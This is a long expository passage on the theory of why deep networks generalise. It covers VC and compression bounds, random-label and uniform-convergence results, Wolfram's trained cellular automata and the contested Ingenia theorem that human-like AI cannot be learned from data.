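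Many learners choose from infinitely many rules, so theorists measure the flexibility of the whole repertoire, called its capacity. The most common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in every way, unless the points lie in a row. They cannot do this for any four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Lines therefore have a capacity of 3. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the classical bound is

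true error ≤ training error + √(capacity / number of training examples)

For lines and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that such a guarantee covers every source of data if and only if the capacity is finite, and that it is stronger when the capacity is smaller. This result gave a mathematical basis to the advice to use a simple family of models, or else to accept somewhat lower accuracy on the training data for the sake of simplicity.

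A neural network's capacity is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. With ten million parameters and 50,000 training images, the bound's last term is √200, or about 14, so the bound limits the error to 1,400 per cent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error can exceed 100 per cent. Even small networks have this problem. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a first layer of 72 hidden units is enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of some 60,000 handwritten digits. A network with a vacuous bound may still do well, but the bound cannot explain why.

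### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation was that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express, so that the network's effective capacity is much lower than its size suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on these labels, with the same settings they had used for the true ones.

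| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than on the true ones. On new images they did no better than chance, because the random labels had no relation to the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Networks could also memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

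This result rules out explaining generalisation with a bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples. On random labels, the first network had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90 per cent. Any such bound must be at least as large as this gap, so it cannot guarantee an error below about 90 per cent on the true labels either, where the measured error was 14 per cent. The same is true of bounds based on how sensitive the training algorithm is to replacing one example, if they ignore the labels.

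Explicit measures against overfitting do not explain the difference, because the networks in the table were trained without them. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the first network's test accuracy rose only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give a simpler argument for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If wrong or ambiguous labels make even the best possible classifier err on 10 per cent of new examples, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but a true error of at least 10 per cent. The gap stays at 10 points or more however much data there is, whereas under the classical guarantee it would shrink towards zero. Such a network may still predict nearly as well as possible, which they call benign interpolation.

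### Bounds that grow with more data

After 2016, theorists looked for bounds that took account of the solutions training finds. Many of these bounds depended on the size of the trained weights, or how far they had moved from their starting values, instead of the number of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after each example. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and increased the bounds almost fivefold. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

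Nagarajan and Kolter traced the failure to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. The technique requires training error and true error to be close for every rule in some set at once. They constructed a case where learning succeeds but this requirement cannot be met. Each example has a few informative numbers that determine its label, +1 or −1, and many more that are pure noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent adds the contribution of the informative numbers to that of the noise and predicts the sign of the total. On a training example labelled +1, the informative numbers contribute 4 and the noise contributes about 32, because the classifier has memorised it. On a new example labelled +1, the informative numbers still contribute 4, but the noise is different and contributes very little, so the classifier makes almost no errors on new data.

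Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the total for an example labelled +1 to 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed set is as probable as the original and cannot be dismissed as an unusual sample. A rule with a true error close to zero can therefore have an error of 100 per cent on a typical data set, so any uniform convergence bound must also be close to 100 per cent. This holds even if the bound covers only the rules that gradient descent produces, all of which generalise well.

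Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it got all of them wrong.

These examples are artificial. The proof also does not cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights, or bounds that limit the gap in only one direction, although most existing techniques limit it in both. It therefore shows that restricting the set of rules more carefully will not always help, but it does not prove that uniform convergence fails for practical networks. Deleting the noise part of the linear classifier leaves a very simple rule with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks are similar, with a simple overall pattern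 and many tiny irregularities that rarely affect predictions.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, give a more general reason for pessimism. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of six inputs and has to guess the other two. Four of the 256 labellings agree with those six labels, one for each way to label the other two inputs. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one right on average. A sophisticated learner therefore does no better on average than one that guesses the opposite of every pattern it notices.

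When all labellings are equally likely, nearly all of them are patternless, like the coin tosses in the first section. The experiment with random labels created this situation, and the networks scored about 10 per cent on ten classes, the rate expected from guessing. The theorem implies that a learner needs some assumption about the data, which statisticians call an inductive bias, but it does not imply that the assumption must be elaborate or specific to one task.

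*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and have much shorter descriptions than random data, and that neural networks are biased towards such problems. It cites a result that a preference for short descriptions is enough for learning when the data themselves have short descriptions. Transformers now handle text, images and many other kinds of data that once had their own specialised methods, which is consistent with this view. Assuming that data are compressible is also much weaker than assuming an exact description of human language, which theorists do not have. But no theorem can prove that real data are compressible, because this is an assumption about the world.

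### Bounds based on compression

Some older bounds can use such an assumption. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each possible rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. After training on n examples, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof extends the argument about 1,000 rules by giving a favoured rule a larger share of the total risk of being misled. The formula does not include the number of parameters. If a rule's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, as in Solomonoff induction, a trained network has a good bound when it fits the data and compresses into a small file. The bound holds even if the rules' weights reflect a poor guess about the world, but it is then likely to be loose.

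With 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, a network that compresses to 1,400 bits has a penalty of about 10 percentage points. The architecture and random starting weights do not count towards this size if the theorist fixes them beforehand. Even so, 1,400 bits is only 175 bytes, whereas ten million ordinary parameters take 40 million bytes.

This bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information, because there is no shorter way to specify them. The penalty is then about 107 per cent, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels can have a much shorter description if the labels follow a pattern.

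Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They used a related method called PAC-Bayes, which bounds the error of a network chosen at random from many similar ones. If small changes to a weight hardly affect the error, an approximate value is enough, and takes fewer bits to describe. Starting from a trained network, they used gradient descent to find a broad region of good weights that gave the lowest bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error were between 16 and 22 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The bounds apply to a network that draws its weights at random from this region for each prediction, not to the original network.

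Later bounds covered harder tasks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a 2022 result showing that, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would give an error of 90 per cent.

Language models presented two further problems. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Their loss, measured in bits, also grows without limit as the probability they gave the actual next token approaches zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the first problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples, and with the second by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens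 and the guessing has a weight of 1 per cent, every token has a probability of at least one in five million, and the loss can't exceed about 22 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues also needed extreme compression, so they trained models that could change only along a limited number of directions from a random starting point. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than nine billion tokens. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds, the reverse of what the classical formula suggests. They took this as evidence against the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data.

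"Non-vacuous" is a low standard, however, because it only means better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound based on a model's active internal features instead of its parameters. For OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly, which is like narrowing the choice from about 50,000 equally likely tokens to 29,000. For Google's larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes meaningful bounds for language models as notoriously hard to derive. Researchers have nevertheless begun to seek them for later stages of training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

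### Wilson's case that there was no mystery

Wilson thinks the success of these bounds shows that theorists had exaggerated the puzzle. In his view, "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He argues that a learner can have a huge range of possible solutions, including complicated ones, and still generalise if it prefers the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

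His simplest example is a polynomial with powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰. Training penalises the square of each coefficient, and the penalty doubles with each higher power. A coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty, while a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, the trained polynomial is close to that line. If the data are pure noise, the higher powers still let it fit them. The same model can therefore generalise from structured data and fit noise, a combination that had seemed strange in neural networks. Wilson also cites work that reproduced the experiments of Zhang and colleagues with Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method.

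Wilson explains double descent in a similar way. As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Beyond that point, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and a larger model has a greater number of simple ones among them. He doubts that gradient descent is essential to this. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and it generalised about as well as a trained one. This method is impractical for large networks, but the result suggests that good solutions may outnumber bad ones. If so, part of the explanation would not depend on the details of local search.

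Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson's account changes the meaning of simplicity. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a set of rules, and a theorem connects the set's capacity to generalisation without assuming that simple rules are more likely to be true. In Wilson's account, simplicity is a property of an individual network, and the bound is tight only if simple networks happen to fit the data. Part of the reason for good generalisation is then a fact about the data that the theorem does not establish. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this fact may be partly due to people, because the way they collect and organise data can leave simple patterns in it.

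They also point out that the length of a description depends on the language used. Wilson replies that a translator between two programming languages takes at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. This is a good answer for the largest data sets, but a single kilobyte would by itself add about 24 percentage points to a bound based on 50,000 images.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson has shown that benign interpolation does not contradict known mathematics, and his bounds use compressibility to distinguish networks that generalise from those that only memorise. But a theorist can calculate such a bound only after training, and it does not predict that gradient descent will find a compressible network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more compressible. He also lists other aspects of deep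 learning that remain poorly understood, including why networks learn useful features so efficiently and why they work on so many kinds of data.

### What a bound certifies

Even the best of these bounds gives a weaker practical guarantee than an ordinary test. If a network mislabels 3 per cent of 10,000 images not used in training, its true error is below about 4.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dziugaite and Roy obtained upper limits on the error of around 3 per cent from held-out data, far below the 16 to 22 per cent from their theory. A bound is useful because it connects a network's success to some property of the network, which a test score cannot do.

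Both methods guarantee only the average error on examples from the same distribution as the data. If one image in ten came from a different distribution, the guarantee of 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 would weaken to about 25 per cent, because the network might get all the unfamiliar images wrong. An average can also hide rare but serious errors. For a language model, the bound covers how well it predicts the next token in documents like those in its training set, not general abilities such as finding a proof or carrying out a long project in an unfamiliar field. Better text prediction has accompanied better performance on such tasks, but no generalisation bound connects the two.

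## Wolfram's trained cellular automata

Compression bounds are useful when a trained network fits into a small file, but a system with a short description can still behave in ways that are hard to explain. The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks trained systems are usually like this. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained systems much simpler than neural networks and examined how they solved their tasks. He concluded that machine learning will not have a general mathematical science of the traditional kind.

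### Cellular automata and irreducibility

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update their colours at each step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

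Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A block of 1,001 black cells therefore loses a cell from each end at every step and disappears at step 501, which anyone can calculate without running the automaton. Rule 146 is the same except that a white cell also turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. From most starting rows it produces a pattern that looks random, and there may be no quick way to work out the millionth row.

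Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. He conjectures that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, but irreducibility is hard to prove for any particular rule.

### Training by random changes

Wolfram's simplest experiment uses three colours, so a rule has 27 outcomes and there are about 7.6 trillion possible rules. The goal is a rule that makes a pattern grow from a single coloured cell, last exactly 40 steps and then die out. Training begins with a rule that turns every cell white. The computer changes one of the 27 outcomes at random, runs the automaton, and keeps the change unless it moves the pattern's lifetime further from 40. This simple local search finds a successful rule without using a gradient.

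Wolfram then trained "rule arrays", which are closer to neural networks. One of two rules is set separately for each cell at each step, much as each connection in a network has its own weight. Training changes one of these settings at a time, at random. In one experiment the options were rules 4 and 146, and the pattern had to last exactly 50 steps. A person could solve this easily by using rule 4, which keeps a lone black cell black, everywhere except at the place and time where the cell should die, and using rule 146 there to turn it white. Training does not normally find this solution. Most of the arrays it finds produce a complicated pattern that happens to die at the right moment, and different runs give very different patterns.

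Other arrays used two logical operations, And (which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1) and Xor (which outputs 1 if exactly one is). Training one array to make a pattern last 30 steps took 1,705 attempted changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Learning a numerical function with sudden jumps took 50,000 changes. A different system, in which each unit takes a majority vote of its inputs, learned the same function in 1,000 changes, but its connections looked random even once it made no errors. A much-simplified transformer learned to continue a sine wave far beyond its training data but failed on a more complicated curve.

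The search method also mattered. When Wolfram tested every possible single change and always made the best one, training on the numerical function got stuck from almost any starting point. Random changes usually worked, partly because the computer also kept changes that made no difference, so the search could continue. Wolfram thinks irreducibility also helps, because it makes the effects of changes so varied that one of them almost always allows further progress.

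### What Wolfram infers

In Wolfram's view, simple programs already produce a huge variety of complicated behaviour, and training selects some that happens to do the job rather than constructing a mechanism for it. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available. Similarly, a person can follow every step of a trained system's computation, but there will usually be no shorter account of why it works.

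Wolfram also infers that people can foresee what a system will do only if its behaviour is reducible, and that a system restricted to reducible behaviour cannot use the full power of computation. He therefore doubts that machine learning could have succeeded as it has if developers had required the results to be understandable.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from looking complicated to being irreducible. Wolfram doesn't prove that his trained systems are irreducible; he says only that one can expect it. Irreducibility concerns how the work of prediction grows as a process continues, so it is not clear what the term means for a pattern that ends after 40 steps. Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) also shows that appearances can mislead. It includes an automaton that starts with a block of n coloured cells and should end with 2n. The pattern looks random before it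 settles, and the time it takes to settle fluctuates irregularly. But a white boundary encloses the random-looking part and never moves outward. The part inside follows a simple rule under which it can't die out by itself, so the boundary keeps moving inward until nothing is left. This short argument shows that the automaton gives the right answer for every n.

The trade-off is also less severe than it sounds, because proving that a program works is different from predicting its output. In the same essay, Wolfram asks why anyone would run a program whose behaviour they could fully predict. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order without knowing what the sorted list will be. Similarly, Wolfram proves that some very small Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, add 1 to any whole number. Such proofs are valuable because tests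 can miss errors. For example, another of his machines adds 1 correctly to every number from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20.

In the 2024 experiments, Wolfram used ordinary engineering methods to design an And-and-Xor array that computes a function of three bits. A reader can follow how this array works, but it is considerably larger than the trained arrays that compute the same function.

### Predictable averages

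Even if every trained solution were irreducible, there could still be laws about how large numbers of parts behave together. Gases are the standard example. An office contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the number in one half of the room typically differs from the expected number by less than one part in a trillion. Similarly, halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure.

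In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that something similar happens in cellular automata. They used coarse-graining, grouping cells into blocks and keeping only a summary of each block. They then looked for a second automaton that predicts the summaries exactly from earlier summaries alone.

Rule 146, which Wolfram later used in his rule arrays, is a good example. If the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, rule 128 predicts the colours of the blocks. Each step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146.

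This follows from what rule 146 does to a run of black cells. The cells inside the run stay black because both their neighbours are black, and the cell at each end turns white. White cells may turn black, but never three in a row, and never beside a black cell that has survived. Any run of three or more black cells must therefore be what remains of a run that was two cells longer one step earlier. For a block to be black after three steps, nine cells must have been black at the start: the block itself and the blocks on either side. This is rule 128 applied to blocks. For example, if ten neighbouring blocks are black and the rest of the row is white, rule 128 removes two blocks per step, so all ten are gone after five steps, which correspond to 15 steps of rule 146. Rule 128 does not predict the random-looking specks that appear around the blocks.

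Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 they knew to be irreducible. It can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. The predictable coarse-graining they found for it was trivial. It marks only where a certain five-cell pattern occurs, and rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is blank after the first step. They could get a more interesting case by running rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells and observing only rule 128. This is contrived, but it shows that an irreducible system can have non-trivial, predictable large-scale behaviour.

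Whether such behaviour is useful depends on the question. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, also studied rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Their coarse-grained version follows traffic jams but not individual cars, which is enough for many purposes. Wolfram accepts that any irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", and he gives the smooth curves of error during training as an example. He doubts that such regularities will show how a network processes information. His doubt is reasonable when the aim is to explain particular answers, but it does not count against laws for the training process as a whole, which learning mechanics seeks.

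Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, reach a similar picture to Wolfram's through a different argument, without citing his experiments. They argue that training typically ends with weights that look random, even for problems with a definite structure, because random-looking arrangements vastly outnumber orderly ones. This kind of randomness can make a theory easier to develop. Since the 1950s, physicists and mathematicians have proved precise laws about large tables of random numbers, although no one can predict the individual entries. Trained weights are not purely random, since they also contain what the network has learned, so these laws would be only a starting point.

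### When training produces a visible mechanism

Wolfram's later experiments suggest that his 2024 solutions were opaque partly because of the tasks he chose. In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), he used the same method of random changes on automata with four colours, but often set more specific goals. In one task, the automaton had to produce three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. A successful run took about 4,000 changes. The patterns became complicated early in training, but the final one was almost entirely simple. Wolfram measured the patterns' complexity by compressing them with standard software. On average, the compressed size rose to a peak and then fell as training continued, while the number of errors fell throughout.

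Requiring robustness had a similar effect. When the goal was a final row with equal numbers of all four colours, many solutions reached equality only at step 50, and changing a single cell usually ruined the result. Wolfram then kept a change only if it also did not worsen the result when the pattern was slightly disturbed. Exact solutions found this way were usually simple.

When the goal was only to survive for 50 steps, most solutions still had no obvious mechanism. Wolfram suggests that this goal constrains the pattern too little to remove the irreducible behaviour. He also expects more unnecessary complexity when training stops early. He applies these findings to biology, but they also weaken his earlier conclusion about machine learning, because developers often train networks on deliberately distorted examples, which similarly requires robustness. However, a specific goal isn't always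 enough to remove this behaviour. The arrays that learned the numerical function in 2024 had a fairly specific goal and still looked random.

### From small automata to language models

In a short favourable note on Wolfram's experiments, Bernstein (2026) suggests that learning in animals and people may also consist of sampling many computations and refining the useful ones. Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, uses Wolfram's lifetime task to study how groups of automata evolve when they share a score. Neither tests whether Wolfram's conclusion holds for large neural networks.

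It may not carry over directly, for several reasons. Wolfram's systems are tiny, and most of them learn by random changes instead of gradient descent. A target such as "last exactly 50 steps" also has no internal structure for a solution to copy, whereas grammar, arithmetic and facts about the world recur across many sentences in language, so a network can represent them once and reuse them.

Researchers have found mechanisms of this kind by examining trained networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the angles using trigonometric identities. It first memorised its training examples, and a penalty on large weights later helped this general method replace the memorisation. The sequence resembles Wolfram's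 2025 experiments, where complexity rose before a simple mechanism appeared.

Language models provide examples too. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. This is a shorter account of why the model works on that task, and Wolfram's argument implies that such accounts should be rare.

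Mechanisms that people can understand may be rare in language models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Better tools might explain more of the remaining cases, or some of them might have no simple explanation. Wolfram's automata show that local search can produce solutions whose workings nobody can summarise, but they do not establish how much of a language model works this way.

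## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Wolfram doubts that anyone can explain trained systems in general, but he accepts that training works. By contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that learning a system with human-like or human-level cognition from data is intractable, meaning that it would take an unrealistic amount of time and data. If they are right, a theorem has settled a large question about AGI even though theorists can still prove little about existing networks.

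Van Rooij and her colleagues, who work in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, make several concessions to their opponents. They assume that cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do, and ask how hard it is to find such a program from examples. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future.

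### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The engineer draws samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. The engineer also has a limit K on the length of a program. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

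Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations from the same distribution. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The engineer need not always succeed, but must do so with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, provided that they are "non-negligible", which means that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

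Suppose there are four possible behaviours and only one is human-like in each situation. Random choice is then right 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that is right 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. The data contain no errors, and the engineer knows that a good enough program exists. Real developers have worse data and higher ambitions, so if even this task is intractable, theirs should be too.

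### The reduction

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no connection with people. A computer receives a number k and can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is 0 or 1. It must determine which of two cases it is in, and it is promised that one of them holds. In the predictable case, an efficient program of length at most k always gives the right y. In the unpredictable case, no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, such a program can beat chance by at most 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30).

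Now suppose that some efficient method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem. A programmer could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat these steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. Answer "predictable" if its accuracy is clearly above one half, and "unpredictable" otherwise.

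Suppose the method succeeds in one run out of 100, and a successful run gives a program with 55 per cent accuracy. In the predictable case, the chance that all 500 runs fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. In the unpredictable case, every program the method can return is right almost exactly half the time, so even the best of 500 is very unlikely to score above 52.5 per cent on 10,000 fresh samples. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer, and it is quick because the learning method is quick.

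But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. No such learning method can therefore exist, provided that no quick method solves NP-hard problems, even one that uses random choices and sometimes errs. This assumption is standard but unproved.

The proof also depends on the limit on the program's length. A program much longer than k might predict well even in the unpredictable case, so its success would not show which case was true. The result may therefore not apply to the oversized networks that developers usually train, although even those networks could not learn some patterns if modern cryptography is secure.

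### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues use the number of possible conversations to illustrate how demanding learning is. As a rough calculation, if a conversation has 1,000 words and only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible conversations. No set of training data could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. In remarks published by ScienceBlog, van Rooij adds that people effortlessly recall things they heard a year ago, or half a lifetime ago, when a conversation calls for them. Guest predicts that natural resources would run out long before machine learning came close to matching this ability.

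Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language or perception. Developers have to use quick methods or stop slow ones early, so the researchers conclude that the resulting systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard and are at best "decoys", which seem human in casual use but make countless errors under rigorous testing. They also argue that developers could not build a mind piece by piece, because quick methods for making and joining the pieces would together be a quick method for making the whole.

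"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" mainly disputes the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. It argues that nobody can claim this without a tractable procedure that provably finds an AGI. That is a fair demand of anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but a forecaster who thinks it is merely likely needs much less, since engineers often succeed without a proof that they will.

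The theorem is also about imitating people. D records what people do, including their mistakes, but a system could do most of the cognitive work that people do without behaving like them. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves, for example, beat every human player, often with moves that few people would consider. Even a proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would therefore leave open whether developers could build a system with general abilities.

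### Explaining minds without building them

Van Rooij and colleagues care more about cognitive science than about forecasts. They oppose "makeism", their name for the view that people can build a mind in a computer and that doing so would be enough to explain it. Some makeists add that no one can explain a mind without building one. Both versions assume that people can build a mind, so both fail if that is infeasible.

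They still think computation is a useful tool for theories of the mind. A researcher can describe a mental capacity as a problem the mind solves, and then ask whether any method could solve it in a realistic amount of time. Suppose a theory implies that people always find the most valuable selection of items that a bag can hold. That problem is NP-hard, so the theory probably credits the brain with more computation than it could do. The researcher would have to revise the theory, perhaps by restricting the cases it covers. This test rules out some theories but leaves more than one. Many procedures sort a list into the same order, for example, so the sorted list does not reveal which procedure someone used.

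Theory-building of this sort is slow, and van Rooij and colleagues think that nobody can automate it. They cite *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (2021), by Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), that paper argues that inferring cognitive processes from behaviour would be intractable even with complete and perfect observations. This does not by itself rule out a theory of intelligence, because a limit on general procedures for finding theories does not prevent scientists from finding particular ones. Physiologists, for example, discovered that human colour vision begins with three kinds of receptor, although they had no procedure guaranteed to explain every possible visual system.

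In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest give a separate reason for not treating a trained network as a theory. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the Moon's gravity, and tide tables still predict well without explaining anything. A network that predicts human behaviour may be like a very large tide table. This is a good point, and it does not depend on the Ingenia theorem, since it would hold even if a network's predictions were perfect.

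### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument's central flaw is a change in the meaning of D. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the learning method has to handle every instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on most of those instances. Its existence would then not provide a quick solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

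The appendix to the original paper does require the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof can work, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this in broad terms since Valiant's work in 1984. The theorem is a worst-case result about distributions, because the learning method has to find a program that does well on average for every distribution, however bizarre.

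Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The same steps would then "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. An even easier task is to decide whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, but a learner needs very few of them to learn this rule. The number of possible conversations is therefore weak evidence that conversation is hard to learn.

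*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about complexity theory in general. Van Rooij seems to have described the result more cautiously at first. Neerlandistiek (2024) reported a talk in which she presented it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a qualification that is missing from the published paper's abstract.

### Attempts at repair

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks this would first require a precise definition of "human-like" and a mathematical description of D, which nobody has. Without that description of the data, theorists can neither guarantee that training on language will succeed nor prove that it must fail.

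The proof allows far too many distributions, even though, as Van Rooij has stressed, it is limited to those that a computer can sample efficiently. For example, a computer could efficiently sample an imaginary world where people answer every question with a cryptographic hash of it, a scrambled string that changes completely if the question changes by one letter. One could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour is so varied that D is almost arbitrary, but nobody has shown that real conversation contains anything like these hashes on a large scale.

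Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, and the results of some algorithms look like noise to anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and if the data include the intermediate steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data omit something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, prediction is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. The complicated algorithms that people carry out probably also exist as computer code, which the training data could include.

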